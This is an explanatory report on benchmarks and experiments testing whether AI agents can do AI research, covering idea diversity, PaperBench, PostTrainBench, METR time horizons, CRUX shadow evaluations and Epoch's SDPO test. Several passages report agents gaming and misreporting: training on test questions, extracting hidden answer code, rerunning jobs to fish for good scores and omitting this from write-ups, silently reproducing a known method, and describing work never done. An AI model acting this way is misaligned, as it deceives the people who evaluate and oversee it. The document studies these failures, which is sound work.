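The 3,800 duplicates per topic raise a problem that scores for individual ideas cannot reveal. Each idea may look reasonable while the collection repeats the same few approaches. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied this problem using 11,683 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts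 of those works to nine models and asked each for a new idea. The paper's own idea served as the human idea.

They then had a language model sort every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven categories for each. The model's labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

The machine ideas clustered heavily around connecting or combining existing work. Depending on the model, between 47 and 64% of them started from the observation that two lines of work were disconnected and needed connecting, compared with 12% of the published papers. Between 23 and 39% of the machine ideas proposed to combine or unify existing methods, compared with 5% of the papers. Human researchers more often changed one specific thing. "Replace" was the main action in 9% of the human ideas but in fewer than 1% of those from the two models the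 team examined more closely.

To measure the spread across categories, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of ideas in category *i*. The value is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly across the categories and 0 if they all fall into one. For the kinds of gap, the published papers scored 0.93 and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

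Letting models reason at length before answering made the clustering worse. With reasoning on, the share of bridging ideas rose from 50 to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and from 52 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not help. Given the same earlier works, the models produced ideas that were on average more similar to one another than to the human idea, so using several models may add less variety than one would hope.

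Part of the difference comes from comparing the models' first ideas with the ideas in finished papers. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. For example, a plan to combine two methods may become a paper about replacing one faulty component after experiments locate the fault. The models had one attempt and no results to learn from. Chen and colleagues accept that agents working interactively might narrow the gap.

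Bridging ideas are not necessarily bad, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, proposed ideas that were about as specific as the human ones and less formulaic in their wording, yet it still favored bridges. The narrow range matters most for the Stanford system's strategy of generating thousands of ideas and keeping the best. Systems that test their own ideas can discard failures more reliably than a ranking model can, but they too can only choose among the kinds of ideas their models propose.

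## Timed tests of research engineering

Around the time of the Stanford experiments, METR and OpenAI released benchmarks that measure how well agents can do experimental work themselves. METR released RE-Bench in 2024, and OpenAI released PaperBench in 2025. In both, agents and human experts attempted the same tasks under time limits. Much of the belief that models falter in long experimental work comes from these results.

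### A fast start and a long plateau

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems. Most come with a scoring function, so a person or an agent can check at any time how good the current solution is.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the main results of 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch and without looking at the original code. An expert would need at least several days for each paper. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in all. Each item checks whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. The agents could not see these schemes. A language model graded the attempts. On those that people had also graded, it scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing gives 0.49 and perfect agreement with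 the human graders gives 1.

Agents had up to 12 hours and one GPU, the kind of chip usually used to train AI models. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that produced the Stanford ideas, did best of the six models, averaging 21.0% of the marks. OpenAI's o1 got 13.2%, and the other four each got less than 10%.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the person who had made the most progress on each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. On the same papers, o1 reached 26.6% in an extended 36-hour run.

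In the first hours, o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still reading the paper, and overtook o1's after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench had shown the same pattern, with agents ahead on short time budgets and humans ahead on long ones.

The size of the human lead is less reliable than the crossover. The human score was the best of three researchers' attempts, while o1's was an average over three runs. The researchers could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, whereas o1 worked alone. Neither difference explains why o1 gained so little from its remaining 35 hours.

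### Why the agents stalled

One cause, which Starace and colleagues found in the logs, was that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often quit early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. When they removed the option to stop and told the models to work piece by piece, o1's score rose from 13.2 to 24.4% and that of o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 2.6 to 8.5%, but Claude's fell from 21.0 to 16.1%. Some of the apparent inability was therefore behavior that different instructions could change. But giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 only brought it to 26.0%, so it had other problems too.

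Writing code was easier for the agents than running experiments. On a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. Each agent also had to submit a script to reproduce the paper's results on a fresh machine. These scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that the agents rarely set up experiments on the scale of the originals.

A common explanation for failure on long tasks is that errors compound. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then

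$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, but only a 37% chance of completing 100 (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.366) and a less than 1% chance of completing 500. On this account, a model can do very well on short tasks and very badly on long ones even if nothing about the long ones is especially difficult. Small improvements in reliability would also make a large difference. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 90%, and it falls to 37% only at 1,000 steps.

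The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects an error. In programming, many errors announce themselves, for example when a program crashes or fails a test. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine out of ten errors completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Repairing that share of errors therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many.

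*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a run in which an AI agent recovered from two failures. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write better code. Its first training run would have taken almost 15 hours and timed out after nearly six. The agent cut the training data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, and the second run succeeded. Then the evaluation program failed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma needed the file because the model also processes images, and downloaded it. After a final round of training, Gemma solved 37% of the test problems, up from 0%.

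Under the simple formula, either failure would have ended the project. The agent recovered, but it lost more than half its time to a training run that a quick estimate would have shown to be too long.

The assumption that repeated attempts are independent is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human working time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, repeated attempts at the same task would usually give mixed results. Many failures must therefore come from something about the task that the model cannot handle, so more attempts don't help.

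Compounding is therefore only a partial explanation, and it applies best to errors that produce no warning. An unfair comparison between two methods, for example, can run without the crash that would alert an agent to a bug, and still give a plausible number. Catching that kind of error takes research taste as well as engineering.

### Scores since 2025

Scores were low in 2024 and early 2025 but later rose. On CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, gets the code running and answers questions about the results. This is easier than PaperBench, where the agent has to write the code. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench when the benchmark appeared in September 2024. Fifteen months later, the team behind the benchmark declared it solved.

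Better models were only part of the reason. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the result depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The team then found that its grading had rejected correct answers on eight tasks and that a ninth was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Fixing these problems raised the score to 95%.

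Some earlier scores may therefore have understated what the models could do, although the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. CORE-Bench is easier than reproducing research in practice, because the team chose code that runs in under 45 minutes and the tasks cover only some of each paper's results.

RE-Bench scores have risen just as sharply, though less evenly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives the share of METR's runs that counted as successes: 9% for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the rate was only 25% for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that METR added to its time-horizon results on the same day as Opus 4.6. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, each with a pass mark, so a modest difference in ability can produce a large difference in the success rate.

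Anthropic has repeated one test with each new model. It gives the model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Clark, a co-founder of the company, lists the average speedups:

| Date | Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
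| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The company therefore calls its model superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment.

The human figure shows how long a person takes to reach a certain speedup, not the largest speedup a person could reach with more time. The speedup is also relative to Anthropic's starting program, which left a lot of room for improvement. Engineers at AI companies have already optimized the code that trains their largest models, so the same model would presumably speed up that code much less. Even so, the test involves repeatedly rewriting, running and timing code, and newer models achieve much larger speedups this way than the models of early 2025 did.

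### Training a model in ten hours

PostTrainBench is closer to the daily work of an AI company. It tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a small raw model, one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. They used four models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. The agents received no training data or starter code and had to choose their own methods.

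In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the raw models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Rank and colleagues got much of the agent's gain without any training, raising the raw models' score to 18.1% by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

By November the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for the researchers' own system, which uses the model GLM-5.2. The best agent closed more than 70% of the gap between the raw and the official models, up from about a third eight months earlier.

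The official models are an imperfect human baseline. Their developers used far more computing power, which favors the humans, but they also wanted models that were good at many things, while the agents could concentrate on a single test. The agents did best on tests where this focus mattered most. On a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly, TrainExplorer scored 92%, compared with 85% for the official models. On competition mathematics, it scored 11%, compared with 29% for the official models.

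Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. A language model checked the runs for cheating, and any run it flagged received the raw model's score.

*TrainExplorer* also identifies a weakness called strategy lock-in, in which general-purpose agents tend to choose a familiar training method at the start and then make only small adjustments to it. To counter this, the researchers built a library of more than 300 papers from which one agent lists possible strategies, and they allowed only one component to change per experiment so that its effect would be clear. Their system switched strategies 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same underlying model, it scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code.

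This improvement came mostly from better decisions about what to try and how to learn from the results, so tactical taste had come to matter even on a task with an automatic score. With one of the four models, the researchers tested the system with each feature removed in turn. The score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage and to 34.2% without the restriction to one change at a time.

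### Time horizons at the edge of the scale

METR's time horizons have also risen quickly from o3's 110 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

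These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and METR was running out of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set took people 16 hours or longer. Cotra adds that for the longest tasks, METR more often had to guess how long people would need.

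Cheating made the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
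| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The second leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the blogger's analysis, so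 the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Across 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily, which is a problem for anyone who extrapolates the trend to a date.

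In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The original estimate of the doubling time was seven months.

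### Choosing the question and deciding what would answer it

Most of METR's original tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so a task that took them eight hours might take an experienced member of a research team much less time.

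A more basic limitation is that people make the most important decisions before the test begins. In PaperBench, the published paper supplies the question, the method and the list of experiments, and its authors clarified anything vague. Anthropic chose training speed as the goal of its test, and Rank and colleagues told each agent which score to raise. In the sparse-attention project, a test of this kind would begin after a researcher had chosen a rule for skipping comparisons and decided that long documents were worth the effort and how much performance loss was acceptable.

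Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that improving a score by trial and error cannot teach an agent which hypotheses to consider or what evidence would settle a question. Without a score to show that an approach has failed, an agent also has to recognize this for itself and decide whether to start over. Anthropic likewise reports that its models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but remain far behind in choosing goals.

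In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that depends on this kind of judgment because it requires deciding what to measure and what result would be informative. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

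## Agents given an open research question

METR's graders judged a single decision, how to design an evaluation. A research project contains dozens of such decisions, each depending on how the earlier ones turned out. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents could take a project from question to answer. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised.

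### Grading by people who had worked on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer, and writes its own paper on that question. The original authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

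The main alternative is to submit machine-written papers for blind review, which is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

The study came from CRUX, a group of researchers from government, universities and non-profits. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the group's first experiment, in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, and succeeded. The research study was meant to be a harder test of the same kind, with a long task and no automatic score.

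Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' personas, which are the stable patterns of behavior that influence how a model acts in new situations. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

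The second question, from a team including Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about models such as TabPFN that make predictions from tables. These models receive rows with known answers, such as past patients and their outcomes, and predict the answers for new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop without warning if the new patients differ from the old ones. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect these drops but not go off for harmless changes, like a switch from pounds to kilograms. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

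Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for GPUs, its own computer and full access to the web. The team set a deadline of five days and later extended it to six. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any point. They could also get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent, a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so the team told these agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

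The original authors rejected both papers:

| Rating | Personas | Predictions from tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### The table project from start to finish

The agent working on tables started well. It considered six approaches, including signals based on the model's gradients and on its attention to each known row. The researchers who wrote both original papers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

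The agent then tested its ideas on real tables that it had altered. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and had rejected all six approaches within fourteen, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. After that, it changed its goal from building an alarm that used the model's internal workings to arguing that no such alarm could work.

The engineering went much better. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. After finishing a first draft, it went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, all ending in a "weak reject", and mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. When a later replication on a second model seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

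The agent stopped with three and a half hours left. Its completion report listed experiments it would run with more time, so the team gave it another day. It submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline, with 59% of its model credits unspent and its own reviewer still recommending a weak reject.

The paper's first main negative claim was that an alarm cannot detect a change in how the rows relate to their answers if the rows themselves look the same. This follows almost directly from the setup, because the alarm receives only the new rows and not their answers. The second was that signals from inside the model do no better than methods that ignore its internal workings. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed signals cannot show that every signal will fail.

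The paper also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier work. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

Rejecting ideas after small tests is a problem even when each test is done correctly. Suppose the chance that an idea is right is *p*, a test detects a real effect with probability *w*, and it reports an effect that isn't there with probability *α*. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

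$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

With *p* at 50%, *α* at 5% and a weak test that detects a real effect 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the effect is real only to 42%. A test that detects a real effect 90% of the time would lower it to about 10%. An agent that drops an idea after one weak test is dropping one that is almost as promising as it was before the test. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas this way left them with the least interesting ones.

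In the table project, however, the agent may have been right to drop the signals it tested. Nguyen had worked with similar signals and agreed that they don't work. Its more serious failures were drawing a general conclusion from six cases and not finding a better approach in the remaining days.

The persona agent made the opposite mistake at first. It had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods but stopped after five hours because quick tests of the first method looked good. Much later, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. David Africa, who graded the paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and said that the five traits the agent studied, such as formality and cheerfulness, appeared hand-picked.

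### Five ways of failing

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures. Three are mainly failures of research taste.

| Failure | What the agents did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of the standard for publication | Relied on hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings | Taste |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Added caveats when a criticism called for a new experiment | Taste, partly ideation |
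| Failure to back out of dead ends | Made small corrections but never restarted the project | Taste |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the model credits unspent | Resource management |
| Instruction drift | Cut exploration short and exceeded the page limit | Instruction following |

The categories overlap. Designing a stronger experiment after a failure requires both a new idea and the judgment that one is needed. The study's coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on their early conclusions. An agent may also leave money unspent because of poor taste, since it has no reason to pay for a larger test if it doesn't recognize that the first was too small.

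Instruction drift occurs because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. On a long project, the scaffold replaces older material with summaries, which can lose rules from the first day. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the credit the team had bought it for the best outside reviewing tool.

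Ordinary software could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by refusing a paper that is too long. But the graders objected mainly to the choice of data, the design of the experiments and the conclusions, so fixing only the resource and instruction problems would probably not have stopped them from rejecting the paper.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. The table agent's own reviewer pointed out that six failed statistics do not prove that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's main objection. But the reviewer listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agent gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

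Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use those judgments to train models to do better research, and their weak research taste might not last long. The experiment can't establish that models are better at judging, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

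### How much two papers can show

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper the original authors would at least weakly accept. Seven of the twelve thought creativity and judgment would be the most likely cause of failure. The group was less accurate about engineering. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of unresolved errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold. Even in June 2026, these researchers underestimated AI agents' engineering ability, as most of Owen's interviewees had two years earlier.

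Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Africa commented that the persona paper missed the point of the original one, which is fair only if the agent could have known what that point was. Some of the other criticisms depend less on the grader's preferences, such as the objection to generalizing from six failed signals to all possible signals.

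Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for the view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They published the reviews and some of the logs so that others could check their interpretation, and they want people who disagree with them to join future studies.

The rules may also have encouraged weak papers. Each agent had to submit something and could not report that it had failed to answer the question, which makes a paper of negative results more attractive. The agents also had six days, much less than the months the original authors had, but did not use all of their time or money.

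A more technical concern is the scaffold used in the main runs, OpenClaw, which works with models from different companies. A conflict with Anthropic's models kept crashing the sessions, and the team's workaround reset the agent 14 times in the table project and five times in the persona project. Each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. The persona paper was about as weak as the table paper despite having fewer resets, so the resets probably weren't the main cause of the weakness.

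As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent did better in finding a real dataset with natural changes, but its experiments were again too small and produced nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, but in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at scale. The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, though the team spent less time adapting Codex to the task.

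They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made.

The models are now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 but had published no results by early December 2026. Newer models have since replaced all three.

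### Epoch AI's attempt to have agents reinvent a method

Epoch AI's test avoids subjective grading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to invent a new method for post-training a language model, implement it, analyze the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch then compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models had never seen.

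*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics problems, a model usually gets a single score for each attempt, so it learns whether it succeeded but not where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program. The model acts as its own teacher by reconsidering its attempt with the feedback in view, and training shifts its original predictions toward the better-informed ones.

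Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, which served as the baseline. The natural measure of success is the share of SDPO's gain that an agent achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

A share of 0% means no improvement over the baseline, and 100% means matching the human researchers. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from outside the task's rules. Owen and Bye put its share at 15% when they counted only the improvement within the rules and compared the methods after similar amounts of training time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

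Both models exaggerated their results. When their methods didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

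The CRUX agents behaved more honestly than the Epoch agents. They abandoned appealing claims when the evidence went against them. The team found five cases of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results, and the main agent had caught all of them. This may be partly because the team had told the main agent to check the subagents' work. The Epoch agents were also trying to raise a number, which gave them something specific to inflate. The studies used different models and tasks, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

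Two newer models did better on Epoch's task, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments and presented a different change, which had little effect on the score, as its main contribution. Neither matched the human result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

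Fable 5.1's failure is a real example of the ambiguous negative result that one of Owen's interviewees imagined in 2024. The method was known to work, so the negative results pointed to a fault in the implementation or setup. A researcher who remembered the paper's results should have looked for the fault before giving up.

Epoch's test is also limited because it used one human method. A successful published method is a demanding standard, since many human projects fail and those seldom become papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the company's models could do, though this restriction cannot explain Sol's result.

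### Results from newer models

Agents have also done badly in later tests of open-ended work. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine leading agents write follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied an unpublished research direction for each follow-up and the conditions it had to meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The CRUX agents' honesty evidently doesn't extend to agents in general.

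Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a benchmark closer to AI research, with 25 machine-learning problems for which agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. Epoch AI has also tested models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The Epoch results are weaker evidence about research because the tasks also include a lot of other work.

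Agents do far better when they can improve a working solution against a fixed score. In *REE* (Xuan 2026), two models beat established expert solutions on more than 80% of 100 scientific problems, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. Epoch's task also had a score, so a score alone doesn't explain the difference. SDPO's advantage came from a new way of using feedback, and the agents achieved only a small part of that advantage by combining methods they already knew.

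### From poor execution to poor revision

In 2025 many people thought that models had good ideas but carried them out badly. They were combining the Stanford novelty ratings with the agents' poor results on long engineering tasks, though the two findings were about different kinds of work.

The CRUX runs support part of the old view. The agents' first ideas again seemed reasonable, at least to people who had worked on the same questions. The agents could now also run hundreds of experiments, repair their own machines and produce a complete paper. They failed when they had to choose a fair test, interpret a disappointing result and think of a better idea. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

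The Stanford experiments and PaperBench both fixed the method in advance, so they could hardly have detected this weakness. Neither showed what a model would do when its first idea failed, which is a normal part of research. The poor choice of data is more familiar, since reviewers of the Stanford proposals had noticed the same fault.

Agents still struggle with execution as well as taste. Owen and Bye conclude from the newer models' failure to reproduce SDPO that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. Agents have become good at running code without crashing, but they are still unreliable at the harder task of getting a new method to work. That task often requires deciding whether a bad result reflects the idea or the implementation, which makes engineering and taste hard to separate.

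These experiments tested agents working alone. A researcher checking the table project after fourteen hours could have told the agent to find real data or try another approach, and the same engineering ability might then have saved weeks of work. How much agents speed up research in practice therefore depends on how often someone has to step in, which neither experiment measured. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress where results are easy to check, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress in every area. They also say it is still unclear whether open-ended research of the kind they tested is necessary for AI to start improving itself.

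## Automated research where progress can be scored

The agents that worked on open research questions could run hundreds of experiments but often chose the wrong ones. Poor choices matter much less on a scorable task, where an automatic measure grades each result, because the agent can propose and test many ideas, keep whatever improves the score and start again from the improved version.

Some arithmetic shows how far cheap trials can replace research taste. Suppose each idea has a chance *q* of improving on the current solution, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* ideas works is

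$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time and who runs five trials has a 67% chance of at least one success. An agent whose ideas work only 2% of the time needs about 55 trials to match that, and 150 trials to reach 95%. When a trial costs a few dollars, running 150 of them may be easier than finding a researcher with good taste.

The formula overstates what the agent can achieve, though. Machine-generated ideas repeat one another, as they did in the Stanford experiments, so 150 trials may test far fewer than 150 different ideas. Some apparent successes may also be luck, as with the reruns in Epoch AI's test.

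### Running ideas instead of ranking them

The first Stanford system ranked its ideas without testing them, with poor results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the ranking with experiments. A model writes an idea in ordinary language, then drafts ten versions of the code at once, with two chances to repair any draft that doesn't fit the existing program. The first version that fits goes into a queue for GPUs, and the model later receives the idea's score.

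The team tried this on two problems. The first was to pretrain a 124-million-parameter language model to a set level of skill at predicting text as quickly as possible. The second was to improve the post-training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model so that it solved more mathematics problems after a fixed training time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 90% of their own pretraining ideas to run. That figure counts every run that produced a result, even if the code didn't do what the idea described. Such mismatches matter less in a search than in a scientific paper, because code that raises the score is useful even if it departs from the plan.

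The search starts with a batch of 50 or 80 new ideas, depending on the problem. In each later round, the system shows the model some earlier ideas that beat the baseline and asks for variants that combine their strengths. It also shows the model a random sample of earlier ideas and asks for something completely different. The two kinds of request each supply half of the second batch, and the share of variants then grows each round. This is a form of evolutionary search, which improves a population of solutions by repeatedly selecting and varying the best ones.

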